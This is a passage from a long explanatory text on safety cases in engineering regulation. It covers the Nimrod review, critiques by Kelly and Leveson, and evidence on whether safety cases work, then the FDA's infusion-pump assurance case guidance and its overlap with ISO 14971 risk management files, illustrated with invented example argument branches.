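Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended well beyond the Nimrod, and he listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the conclusions were right. He called the result "paper safety". At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector had similarly testified that auditors of railway safety cases chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

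The review nevertheless recommended that the MOD keep safety cases, but slim them down, stop contracting them out to industry, and give front-line maintainers and operators a major part in writing them. Each aircraft type would have a single concise case, backed by one risk register. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. He proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

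He wanted the regulator to own the new cases and to draw them up jointly with the armed services. This is hard to reconcile with independent review, because the regulator would have been judging its own work.

The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government's response included a new military aviation authority. The Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case" and the MOD's longer definition, and it expects whoever operates an aircraft to manage the risks and make the case. Its audits later found that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially while the MOD was buying new aircraft. Too often the "case" was a store of evidence with no argument connecting it, a fault Kelly had complained of years earlier.

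### Kelly's seven traps

In 2008, between the crash and the review, Tim Kelly published a short article called *Are Safety Cases Working?* He described seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises in its manual:

- The "apologetic" safety case. Engineers write it after the design is final, and explain away any problem they find because a redesign would cost too much.
- The document-centric view, which Kelly considered perhaps the biggest trap. The team sets out to produce a document, and nobody tries to understand what makes the system safe or unsafe.
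- The approximation to the truth. A diagram claims that every identified hazard has an acceptable remedy and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the story is more complicated.
- The prescriptive safety case. Authors work through a standard clause by clause or reuse an old structure, until every case in the industry looks alike.
- Shelf-ware. Nobody consults the case after its acceptance. The Nimrod case was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.
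- The imbalance of skills. Organisations train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them.
- The illusion of pictures. Colourful, hyperlinked diagrams make readers more confident than the reasoning warrants.

Haddon-Cave thought that many people who wrote safety cases should have to read Kelly's article, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings and traps described in the review. Kelly still believed in the method. All seven traps are ways of applying it badly, and a careful team could in principle avoid them.

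### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem with safety cases starts with their aim. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to show that a system is safe are particularly prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to ignore evidence against it.

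The Nimrod shows how this can happen. An engineer who has to show that fires in the bay are under control looks for a suppression system and stops once they find one in the paperwork. An engineer who has to work out how the bay could catch fire must ask what gets hot, for how long, and where leaking fuel would go. Given the same aircraft and documents, the second engineer is far more likely to find H73.

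*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* accepts the danger and says that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. That is sound advice, but it gives a team under commercial pressure no reason to follow it. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, replied that writing the argument down exposes it to criticism, whereas engineers who merely comply with a standard may never state why they believe the result is safe. The contributor conceded, however, that the many safety cases written in retrospect supported Leveson's view.

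Confirmation bias may also affect the reviewer. In *NYTimes* (2014), another thread on the list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that a regulator who reads a persuasive case may adopt its author's way of thinking instead of opposing it. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was so serious, it did not badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs. His question suggests that the bias depends on how reviewers work, and that other forms of regulation need protection against it too.

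The most detailed defence came from Peter Wilkinson, who had some stake in the outcome because he had helped to develop the British offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he argues that rigorous challenge by a capable regulator is the remedy for confirmation bias, and that Leveson gives it too little attention. He also disputes her statement that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates", correctly noting that she cites no source for it. But the British figures he points to begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they cannot show that it lowered the accident rate.

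Wilkinson's remedy depends on the reviewer doing the job. In the Nimrod case, two organisations should have challenged the manufacturer, but neither read its reports properly. Appointing an independent reviewer achieves little unless that reviewer has the time and skill to look for what is missing and can annoy the customer without serious consequences.

The other remedy is to start early. Kelly recommended beginning the safety case while its findings could still change the design, and guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence calls for an outline case before much technical data exists. This was not possible for the Nimrod, whose flaws were between 12 and 32 years old when work on its safety case began. For such aircraft, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended identifying the hazards, checking the controls and stating where further work was needed, rather than reconstructing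 the case that should have been written originally. The case should conclude that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe.

### Studies of whether safety cases work

Both sides have argued mostly from principle and from individual accidents. Researchers have tried several times to collect evidence more systematically, but they have relied heavily on what people in the industry report.

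The consultancy Vectra published an early literature review of the British safety case regime in 2003, covering its "perceived" benefits and disadvantages. According to Wilkinson's quotations from the review, there was good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and some organisations had thought about their operations in a structured way for the first time. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

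The Health Foundation, a British health charity, funded a comparison of practice across industries to see whether healthcare providers should adopt safety cases. Mark Sujan and colleagues published the lessons from it in 2016 and pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation.

NASA commissioned two reports on assurance cases more broadly from Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. The first (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. The second (2017) drew on the literature and interviews with practitioners to examine what it means for assurance cases to "work". It extracted seven claims, none of which is that assurance cases reduce accidents. The claims include that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification.

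Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, who are all at York, where much of the method originated, reviewed this work in *Safety Cases* (2021) and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. The literature behind the second NASA report included very little systematic empirical work, and they regarded accounts of successful projects such as the Channel Tunnel as little more than detailed anecdotes. They added that the value of most other safety activities is also largely unmeasured, including that of the detailed prescriptive standards some critics prefer.

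### Measuring rare accidents

The simplest study would compare accident rates before and after a safety case regime began, but major accidents are too rare for this to work. In an invented example, a country's offshore platforms together have one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of twenty years without an accident is e^−2, or about 14%, if safety cases have no effect, and e^−1, or about 37%, if they do, so an accident-free twenty years would be only weak evidence that they work. Researchers would need about two centuries of records to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, even if they knew the original rate exactly.

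Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson notes that they do not correlate with the risk of a major disaster. The effect of safety cases is also hard to separate from that of other changes. After Piper Alpha, the government introduced safety cases, moved responsibility to a new regulator and greatly increased its budget within a few years, so even a clear fall in accidents would not show which change had caused it.

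Habli and colleagues recommend studying the steps between writing a safety case and preventing an accident. If safety cases prevent accidents, they probably do so by changing what engineers know and what they build, and researchers can observe both. In their example, some aircraft software teams would write a structured safety case in GSN, others would keep a detailed hazard log, and others would produce the documents that the aviation software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well each team understood the ways its software could contribute to a hazard, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

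They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to a conventional braking system but might reduce such events in software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They present both as hypotheses to test, but doubt that industry would pay for such a study and consider observational case studies more feasible.

Researchers can study some questions about safety cases without accident data. For example, they could plant errors in a safety case, such as a reference to a fire suppression system that does not exist, and count how many reviewers find them. This would not measure accident rates, but it would test whether reviewers provide the competent challenge on which Wilkinson's defence depends.

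Anyone who cites the original regimes as a precedent can say that experienced engineers and regulators have found safety cases useful, and that there are plausible reasons why they would be. The studies up to 2021 do not establish that safety cases lower accident rates.

The Nimrod safety case also shows the limits of judging an adaptation by the seven features. It had a hazard log, a responsible project team and an independent adviser, so on a quick reading it had several of the features. An infusion pump maker or a car company could likewise have all seven on paper. It matters more whether the people who use the system helped to find the hazards, and whether any reviewer has ever sent a case back.

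## The FDA's request for infusion pump assurance cases

In April 2010, six months after Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the makers of infusion pumps for safety cases, which it at first called "assurance cases" and later "safety assurance cases". Unlike CESG, which had tried out security cases on its own evaluators without asking vendors to write them, the FDA asked the manufacturers directly and could keep their pumps off the market.

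### What a pump does and how it harms

An infusion pump delivers fluid, such as a painkiller, an antibiotic, insulin or liquid food, through a tube into a patient's body at a controlled rate. A nurse, or a patient at home, sets the rate and duration. A pump can deliver very small volumes precisely, which reduces medication errors. Some pumps drive a syringe with a piston, some squeeze the tube with rollers, and the simplest are elastic balloons. According to market research cited by the FDA, American hospitals and other healthcare settings had over two million external pumps in 2006.

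It can also introduce its own errors. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) describes a software fault called "key bounce", which made a pump occasionally register one press of the zero key as two. A nurse who meant to set 10 millilitres an hour could have set 100. Other pumps did not make clear whether the nurse should enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and pounds entered as kilograms give 2.2 times the intended dose. Alarms failed to sound, or sounded for no reason. Housings broke in routine use, batteries failed early, and some pumps caught fire.

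The FDA received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps between January 2005 and December 2009, according to the Federal Register (2010). About 1% were reports of deaths, 32% of serious injuries and 64% of malfunctions. One percent is roughly 560 reports, which is consistent with the "more than 500" deaths given by the trade site Medical Device Network. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in that period. The FDA put 14 of them in Class I, which means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and 70 in Class II, which means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm.

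These figures may include deaths and injuries that pumps did not cause, because a manufacturer has to report an event when the information reasonably suggests that its device may have contributed, and many patients on pumps are already very ill. The figures presumably also omit events that went unreported. The FDA found similar problems across manufacturers and pump types, and concluded that many came from design faults that the makers could have foreseen. It also admitted that dealing with each failure separately had not worked. On 30 April 2010 it told the manufacturer Baxter to recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States, because the company had long failed to correct serious problems.

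### Clearance by comparison

Most infusion pumps reach the American market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before selling the device and compares it with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The FDA then decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". If the new device has the same intended use but different technology, the manufacturer must provide data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that the FDA finds not substantially equivalent may need premarket approval, which is a more demanding route.

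A pump manufacturer would typically submit a table comparing the new device with its predicate, the older device, on points such as intended patients, delivery accuracy and how quickly each detects a blocked tube. Two pumps can match in every row even if one has a key-bounce fault. The FDA also expected most new or modified pumps to differ technologically from their predicates, so it regularly had to judge whether a difference mattered.

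The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a paper justifying the request to the White House budget office, explains that when a manufacturer changed a pump, its analysis usually covered the effects on the part it had changed. An assurance case for the whole pump would help a reviewer see effects elsewhere. The aim was to show that the pump was "comparably safe", which differs from Kelly's "acceptably safe" and from ALARP.

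### From the draft to the final text

The FDA issued its draft guidance on 23 April 2010, along with a letter to all pump manufacturers. The agency listed 56 potential hazards in the draft and asked manufacturers for an assurance case covering those that applied to their pump. It also intended to turn the draft into a "special control", a regulation that would have required makers of new and existing pumps to follow the recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent.

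Manufacturers were unsure what the FDA wanted. Baxter asked the agency to wait 12 to 18 months and clarify the most confusing provisions, including the assurance case, according to FDAnews' *Draft Infusion Pump Guidance Needs Work, Devicemakers Say*. But few companies commented on the draft, which puzzled an FDA official, according to FDAnews' *FDA Surprised by Lack of Industry Interest in Infusion Pump Guidance* (2010). In August 2010, The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported the FDA's view that manufacturers' first attempts had not been particularly successful.

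The FDA treated the next two years as a trial and studied 30 submissions that manufacturers made between April 2010 and August 2012. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports the results. With safety cases, manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but the FDA's review time did not change significantly. The agency cleared more pumps, and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions.

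These results are encouraging about the process, but they are weak evidence that the pumps were safer. There were only 30 submissions, and the FDA's summary does not describe a comparison group. Clearances may have risen because manufacturers understood their pumps better and fixed problems before the FDA found them, or because well-organised arguments persuaded reviewers more easily, which is the effect Leveson worried about. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking how the cleared pumps performed in hospitals.

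Manufacturers and the FDA also disagreed about the cost. The agency first allowed one hour for each of the 56 hazards, and doubled this after a commenter objected. A Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014), sets out the estimates that followed:

| Source of the estimate | Time to prepare one case |
|---|---|
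| FDA, first estimate | 56 hours |
| FDA, revised estimate | 112 hours |
| A commenter, for an experienced team | 560 hours |
| An informal survey of manufacturers, average | 12.83 person-months |
| The same survey, highest answer | 36 person-months |

At 160 hours a month, the survey's average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's revised figure. The FDA kept its estimate, replying that only the writing should count, because most of the effort went into identifying hazards and finding ways to control them, which manufacturers already had to do under other rules. If the FDA was right, the survey suggests that many companies were doing or redoing their hazard analysis while they wrote the case. That would be a benefit, and the one Barrell had hoped offshore operators would gain from preparing their own safety cases.

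The FDA did not plan to hire more reviewers for safety cases, and it did not expect safety cases to lengthen reviews. HSE, in contrast, more than doubled its offshore staff in one year when it began assessing safety cases. The FDA did increase its inspections. From November 2011 it inspected all 20 registered manufacturers then making pumps, and it reports that findings improved.

### What the final guidance asks for

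The FDA published the final text, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, on 2 December 2014. Section 5 closely follows the MOD's definition of a safety case, but the argument has to show that the pump adequately addresses its hazards. The document's references include Kelly's thesis, the MOD's Defence Standard 00-56 and work on medical devices by Weinstock and Goodenough, who had also written the buffer overflow example.

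The case has the usual claims, argument and evidence, and the evidence can be test data, analysis, established facts or expert opinion. The manufacturer may use any format, but the FDA asks for an executive summary if the format is unfamiliar. The system includes the pump, the tubing, any network the pump connects to, the patient, the user and the surroundings.

The FDA names four hazards that every case should cover:

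| System hazard | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Infusion delivery error | The right drug, but at the wrong dose, rate or time, or to the wrong patient or place in the body |
| Incorrect therapy | Someone selected the wrong drug |
| Biological or chemical contamination | Unintended contact with a substance, or an unintended reaction to the intended one |
| Traumatic injury | Burns, cuts, electric shock, or air entering the bloodstream |

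It then gives examples of their possible causes in eight tables: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological and chemical, and use. A kinked tube is an operational cause, and interference from a mobile phone is an environmental one. A buffer overflow is a software cause, since it can stop a pump without an attack. The "use" table includes nurses who ignore warnings that appear too often, and pets and vermin that damage a pump at home.

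The FDA added advice from its experience of reviewing cases, mainly to include a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which it calls a confidence case. This supports the main argument, that the design controls every listed hazard, by giving reasons to trust the list. The introductory security example that Mohamad and colleagues used assumed completeness without arguing for it.

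The manufacturer should also provide a traceability analysis, which links each hazardous situation to at least one control and each control to tests on the final design. It should justify its criteria for accepting a control. FDA reviewers compare the case with reports from pumps already in use. A similar check would have exposed the wrong leak rate in the Nimrod safety case.

Like Kelly, the FDA recommends starting the case alongside the design and maintaining it throughout the device's life. A manufacturer can reuse a pattern from an earlier case but should check that it fits, and each new pump should have its own case.

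### A branch for over-infusion

Over-infusion, in which the patient receives too much fluid or gets it too fast, is a kind of infusion delivery error. The branch below covers three of its causes. The pump and all the figures are invented, but each cause comes from the FDA's tables.

- Claim 1: The pump is adequately safe for giving painkillers to adults on hospital wards.
  - Context: one model of pump with one model of tubing, trained nurses, rates of 1 to 200 millilitres an hour.
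  - Claim 2: The design adequately controls the causes of infusion delivery error.
    - Claim 2.1: The pump does not deliver a harmful excess of the drug.
      - Strategy: argue over each cause in the hazard analysis.
      - Claim 2.1.1 (calibration): The pump delivers no more than 5% above the set rate.
        - Justification: a 5% excess of any drug on the label stays within its safe range.
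        - Evidence: 30 production pumps ran for 24 hours at 1, 50 and 200 millilitres an hour, in warm and cold rooms, with the bag at its highest and lowest positions. The largest excess was 3.8%.
      - Claim 2.1.2 (free flow): Gravity does not drain the bag into the patient when a nurse opens the pump's door.
        - Control: a clamp closes the tube before the door can open.
        - Evidence: in 600 openings with the bag at its highest position, no fluid passed.
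      - Claim 2.1.3 (key bounce): One press of a key enters one digit.
        - Control: the software ignores a second signal from the same key within 0.2 seconds.
        - Evidence: a test rig pressed the keys 10,000 times, and the pump registered 10,000 digits.

The calibration claim follows the FDA's advice closely. The manufacturer tested the complete system at the limits of its range for a full infusion, varied the conditions that affect flow, and justified its 5% error limit by the drugs the pump will deliver. But the manufacturer tested new pumps, and pumping mechanisms drift. The branch needs a further claim that hospitals will recalibrate the pump before the error exceeds 5%, with evidence that they can do this by following the instructions.

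The key-bounce test isn't enough on its own. After 10,000 presses without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital with 500 pumps, each receiving twelve key presses a day, would see nearly two doubled digits a day. The manufacturer therefore needs a second control, such as a limit that stops the nurse from starting an infusion at ten times the normal dose. The FDA's tables include users who work around such limits when they have to do it often, so the manufacturer also needs evidence that the limit works when nurses use the pump. It can collect this in the human factors study that the FDA asks for.

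The software fix also creates a new hazard. If a nurse types 100 quickly, the pump may ignore the second zero and register 10, so the patient gets a tenth of the intended painkiller. The FDA asks manufacturers to examine every safety control for faults like this. A control may fail to act, act in a way that is itself unsafe, act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long. For this part, the guidance cites *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases.

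A reviewer with the FDA's tables would also notice that the free-flow claim covers only an open door. The tables list a broken valve, a cracked tube that lets in air, and a pump mounted much higher than the patient as other causes. A traceability analysis would not catch these omissions, because it starts from the situations the manufacturer has already identified. The confidence case might catch them if it had to explain how the manufacturer searched for causes, which complaints and recalls it read, and whether any nurses took part.

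### A recommendation that still stands

The final guidance is not binding, although its Federal Register notice still refers to the 2010 version as a "special control" draft. In the guidance, "should" means that the FDA recommends something but does not require it, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA also appeared to soften the draft. The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* reported that the agency no longer seemed to expect a clinical study every time.

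The law does require the manufacturer to submit data for comparing the pump with a predicate device, to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and to run a quality system. The FDA can refuse a pump that it does not find equivalent, and it may withhold clearance because of what inspectors find at the factory. A manufacturer without a safety case would have to satisfy the same reviewers by other means, so manufacturers are under considerable pressure to write one. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's catalogue entry for its guide to assurance cases (AAMI, 2019) overstates the legal position by referring to the FDA's "requirements" for pumps.

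The FDA's request for safety cases has changed little since 2014. In August 2017 the FDA ended a separate paperwork approval for them, because it already counted the work under the 510(k) process. In the notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017), it wrote that the pump guidance still represented its current thinking. In June 2023 the FDA replaced its 2005 guidance on software documentation and added a cover note to the pump guidance, which left the request for a safety case unchanged. Pumps had been classed as a "Major" level of concern; manufacturers should now generally follow the recommendations for "Enhanced" documentation, though the level can vary with the device. In September 2026 the FDA's website still listed the pump guidance as final.

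### Recalls after the guidance

The FDA said it wanted to reduce recalls and injuries, but its account of the initiative reports better inspections and smoother clearances and gives no count of recalls or injuries after 2009. *8 of the Biggest Infusion Pump Fails*, published in the trade magazine MD+DI in May 2015, noted that pumps still accounted for a substantial share of Class I recalls. This is evidence that the problem persisted, but it is a poor test of safety cases. The final guidance was less than six months old and covers new and modified pumps, while hospitals still had many older ones.

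Even complete recall figures would be hard to interpret. Suppose that Class I recalls had halved, from 14 in one five-year period to 7 in a later one. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would still be about a 9% chance that 7 or fewer of those 21 recalls fell in the later period. The FDA also inspected every manufacturer and pressed them to report problems properly, which could increase recalls and reports even while the pumps were improving. A useful study would compare pumps that had a safety case with pumps of similar age and type that did not, and would adjust for how many patients used each.

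Outsiders would struggle to do this because a safety case is part of a 510(k) submission, and the FDA protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information in those submissions. Researchers can read the guidance but generally can't read the arguments that manufacturers wrote in response.

The FDA's request may also have delayed new pumps. Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed pumps, said that preparing safety cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps* reports that industry speakers at an earlier FDA workshop accepted that stricter rules might reduce recalls, but warned that safer designs could reach hospitals later. Patients remain on older pumps during any delay, so a fair assessment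 would have to count injuries on those pumps as well.

In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases as part of a plan to strengthen the 510(k) route, with infusion pumps as the initial test. Six years later, its notices on safety cases still covered only pumps. The 2014 guidance applies to pumps in the FDA's middle risk class. For pumps that form part of a higher-risk system, the FDA says only that the guidance may be useful. AAMI's guide extends the method to medical devices generally, but AAMI is an industry association and its guide is only advice.

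### Equivalence in place of ALARP

The pump guidance does better on the seven features than the voluntary security cases. It asks for a hazard analysis, an explicit argument and a precisely defined system. The manufacturer is responsible for the product, and an independent reviewer can reject it. Reviewers also challenged manufacturers' early cases. The guidance asks manufacturers to test the pump with the people who will use it, whereas the staff at the Nimrod's base had no part in its safety case. The guidance is weaker on upkeep. The FDA recommends keeping the case up to date, but its reviewers would normally see it again only when the manufacturer submits a change. That should happen fairly often, since the agency expects most modifications to a pump to need a new submission.

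The largest departure is in the acceptance criterion. The manufacturer has to show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on sale, rather than reduce each risk until it is ALARP. Suppose an existing pump lets fluid run freely once in 100,000 infusions, and a three-dollar clamp would reduce this to once in a million. Under ALARP the manufacturer would almost certainly have to fit one, but under equivalence it could argue that its pump matches the existing one without the clamp.

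Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If each generation of pumps were 2% worse than the last, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the tenth would be 22% worse than the original. The standard is also only as good as the pumps on the market, which in 2010 were the ones that had prompted the initiative.

Equivalence does have practical advantages. Nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life, and the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides whether the comparison succeeds. The request for a safety case may also push manufacturers to do more than match the predicate, because the case should show that the design adequately addresses the causes of all four hazards, including causes that the predicate handled badly. How much more they do depends on the reviewer, since the FDA lets the manufacturer propose and justify what counts as adequate.

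The FDA's other main change was to supply a list of hazards, whereas offshore operators and MOD contractors had to find their own. The FDA had over 56,000 reports from across the industry, far more than any one manufacturer would normally have, so even an inexperienced company could start from its competitors' mistakes. But a list can also lead people to work through it item by item, which Kelly had warned against, and the FDA's early cost estimate, calculated in hours per hazard, somewhat encouraged this. In the final text, the FDA presents the tables as examples and tells manufacturers to look for other hazards themselves. Reviewers can use the confidence case to check whether they did.

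## Assurance cases beside ISO 14971 risk management files

Much of what goes into a pump's assurance case is already in its risk management file. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires the manufacturer to keep one for each device. A company that has to produce both may reasonably suspect that it is doing the same work twice.

### The ISO 14971 process

The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), replaced the 2007 edition. It covers a device from conception to disposal and includes software and security. It distinguishes between a hazard, a hazardous situation and harm, which people often confuse. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the mains voltage inside a pump. A hazardous situation exposes somebody to the hazard, as when a nurse with wet hands picks up a pump with a cracked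 casing. Harm is the resulting injury or damage, in this case an electric shock.

The manufacturer works through these steps:

1. It states the device's intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, and lists the hazards.
2. For each hazard, it works out the sequences of events that could lead to a hazardous situation.
3. It estimates the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its probability. One common method multiplies the chance that the situation arises by the chance that it then injures someone.
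4. It compares the risk with acceptability criteria that it has already written into a risk management plan.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds controls. It should prefer a safer design to a protective measure such as an alarm, and either of these to a warning in the instructions.
6. It verifies that each control is present in the device and that it works, and checks whether the control creates new hazards.
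7. It judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. If this is still too high and no further control is practicable, it may weigh the risk against the medical benefit.
8. It evaluates the residual risk of the whole device and reviews the work before the device goes on sale.
9. It collects information from production and use, and reopens the analysis if something relevant to safety turns up.

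The risk management file holds the records of all this. For each hazard, a reader must be able to trace the analysis, the controls, their verification and the residual risk.

ALARP compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, whereas step 7 compares it with the device's benefit, usually to the same patient who bears the risk. A risk that would be intolerable in a pump for vitamins may be acceptable in one for a cancer drug. The 2019 edition gives benefits more attention than the previous edition did. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the 2020 guidance on applying the standard goes further and says manufacturers must always evaluate a device's overall residual risk in relation to its benefits.

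ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the levels, so the manufacturer chooses them. Once a risk meets those criteria, the standard does not require the manufacturer to reduce it further, even if another control would cost almost nothing. A manufacturer can write into its criteria that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and a regulator can demand more than the standard does. A file can therefore comply with ISO 14971 even when the manufacturer alone has decided how much risk is acceptable.

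### A flat battery in the file and in the case

Hospital pumps have batteries so that patients can walk around. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, use the hazard of a flat battery to compare a bare safety requirement with a full argument. The entry below, with invented figures, shows how a risk management file might treat the same hazard.

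| Column in the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump stops delivering the drug |
| Sequence of events | A nurse unplugs the pump for a walk; nobody plugs it in again; the battery runs out |
| Hazardous situation | A patient who needs the drug to maintain blood pressure receives none |
| Harm | Collapse, rated "critical" |
| Initial risk | The battery runs out in 1 of 2,000 infusions and harms 1 in 50 of those patients: 1 in 100,000 |
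| Control | Light and sound alarms start 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out |
| Verification | 60 discharge tests; every alarm started on time |
| Residual risk | Nurses respond in time to 98% of alarms: 1 in 5 million |
| Decision | Acceptable; the limit for critical harm is 1 in a million |

The branch below uses the same hazard, control and tests, and most of its claims come from Weinstock and Goodenough.

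- Claim 1: The design adequately controls the hazard of a flat battery.
  - Context: adult hospital wards, trained nurses.
  - Claim 1.1: A nurse learns about the battery early enough to plug the pump in, but not so early that the nurse ignores the alarm.
    - Claim 1.1.1: The alarms start 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out.
      - Evidence: 60 discharge tests, with new and worn batteries and with light and heavy electrical loads.
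      - Evidence: an analysis of the formula that estimates the remaining charge.
    - Claim 1.1.2: Ten minutes is long enough on these wards.
      - Evidence: in a trial on one ward, nurses took up to seven minutes to reach the pump.
    - Claim 1.1.3: Nurses hear the alarm and recognise it among the other alarms on the ward.
      - Evidence: none yet.

The discharge tests support only Claim 1.1.1. The file's 98% figure depends on Claims 1.1.2 and 1.1.3, and nobody has tested Claim 1.1.3. If nurses respond in time to only 80% of alarms, the risk is 1 in 500,000, twice the manufacturer's limit. The table hides this because the "verification" and "residual risk" columns are adjacent, and a reader naturally assumes that the verification supports the residual risk figure.

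This gap also falls short of the standard, because step 6 requires the manufacturer to verify that a control works, and an alarm that nobody hears does not work. A careful auditor could raise the same objection from the file alone. The branch makes the gap easier to find and makes it harder for the manufacturer to enter a figure without giving its source.

An assurance case also raises the question of why the requirement is ten minutes. A team that has only the requirement can test it thoroughly and never learn that ten minutes is too short in a ward with one nurse on duty at night.

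The other addition concerns the hazard list. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to check that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified, but this check does not catch any it missed. The sequence in the table starts when a nurse unplugs the pump. If a charging fault has left the battery empty, the pump can stop immediately, with no ten-minute warning. A confidence case could reveal this, because the FDA's tables list a battery that will not charge.

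### Weinstock and Goodenough's proposal

Weinstock and Goodenough published their proposal in October 2009, six months before the FDA's request. They set out to write a complete assurance case for an imaginary pump, based loosely on a reference design from the University of Pennsylvania. With limited resources, they completed only the part about a nurse programming the pump, which alone was too large to read comfortably on one sheet of paper. This is some evidence for the manufacturers' complaints about cost, because they were specialists in the method and had no real product to test.

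They argued that a case should be organised around hazards, because some requirements are impossible to meet. No pump can guarantee that it "delivers the prescribed amount of the prescribed product" if a nurse enters the wrong rate or the tube is blocked. A manufacturer can still argue that the design reduces the chance of a wrong dose and raises an alarm when one is likely.

One claim in their example is that experience shows few programming errors, and the evidence is a log in which staff record the errors they discover. The log misses errors that nobody discovers, and a new pump has no log. They warn about this weakness themselves later in the report, where they class the rarity of past problems as only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control.

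They expected assurance cases to make FDA reviews faster and more accurate, and to let reviewers check only the affected branches after a design change. They also wanted the FDA's existing advice turned into reusable patterns. For example, a manufacturer's test of its user interface can mislead if the volunteers are more capable than ordinary nurses, have had more recent training, or get help from the staff running the test. A pattern would include a claim ruling out each of these problems, which the manufacturer would have to support.

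Proponents of reusable argument patterns thought that once a pattern had succeeded in one submission, a reviewer could check its assumptions and the new evidence without going through the whole argument again. This would save time, but any mistake in the original argument would carry over into every later submission that reused it. In the FDA's trial, however, review time did not change significantly.

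Weinstock and Goodenough suggested a pilot with willing companies, perhaps starting with off-the-shelf components that many devices share. An FDA employee had worried that optional assurance cases would create a "digital divide" between manufacturers. Weinstock and Goodenough warned that forcing companies to adopt the method without broad industry support would probably fail. The FDA requested assurance cases soon afterwards, and the first responses were poor, as the two had feared. But manufacturers later improved, so the warning was only partly right.

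### AAMI's guidance, TIR38

The device industry wrote its own guidance on assurance cases. According to slides from the systems-engineering society INCOSE (2011), Pat Baird of Baxter presented an assurance case template from AdvaMed, the industry's trade association, and described an AAMI working group that would write a technical report. That report was TIR38, first issued as *Medical device safety assurance case report guidance* (AAMI, 2014). It has chapters on the confidence case and on common mistakes.

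A second edition, AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), replaced it in January 2019 and was still current in mid-2026. In July 2019 the FDA added the new edition to its list of recognised standards, which manufacturers can use to show that they meet FDA rules. Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Recognizes Standards for Medical Device Interoperability, Safety Assurance Cases* that it was the first document on that list about safety assurance cases.

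In the 2019 edition, AAMI treats the case as a detailed version of the risk management report, the summary ISO 14971 requires before a device goes on sale, and says the manufacturer should keep it in the risk management file. On this view, the case replaces a document the manufacturer had to write anyway, and it can share test reports with the table.

### Duplicated paperwork or missing reasoning

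Manufacturers who object to duplication have a good argument, because the FDA's own reply on cost was that they already had to identify and control hazards under other rules. If so, a company might ask what it gains by writing up the same work again. It also has to keep two descriptions of each control consistent. If an engineer changes the battery alarm from ten minutes to eight and updates only the table, the assurance case is wrong.

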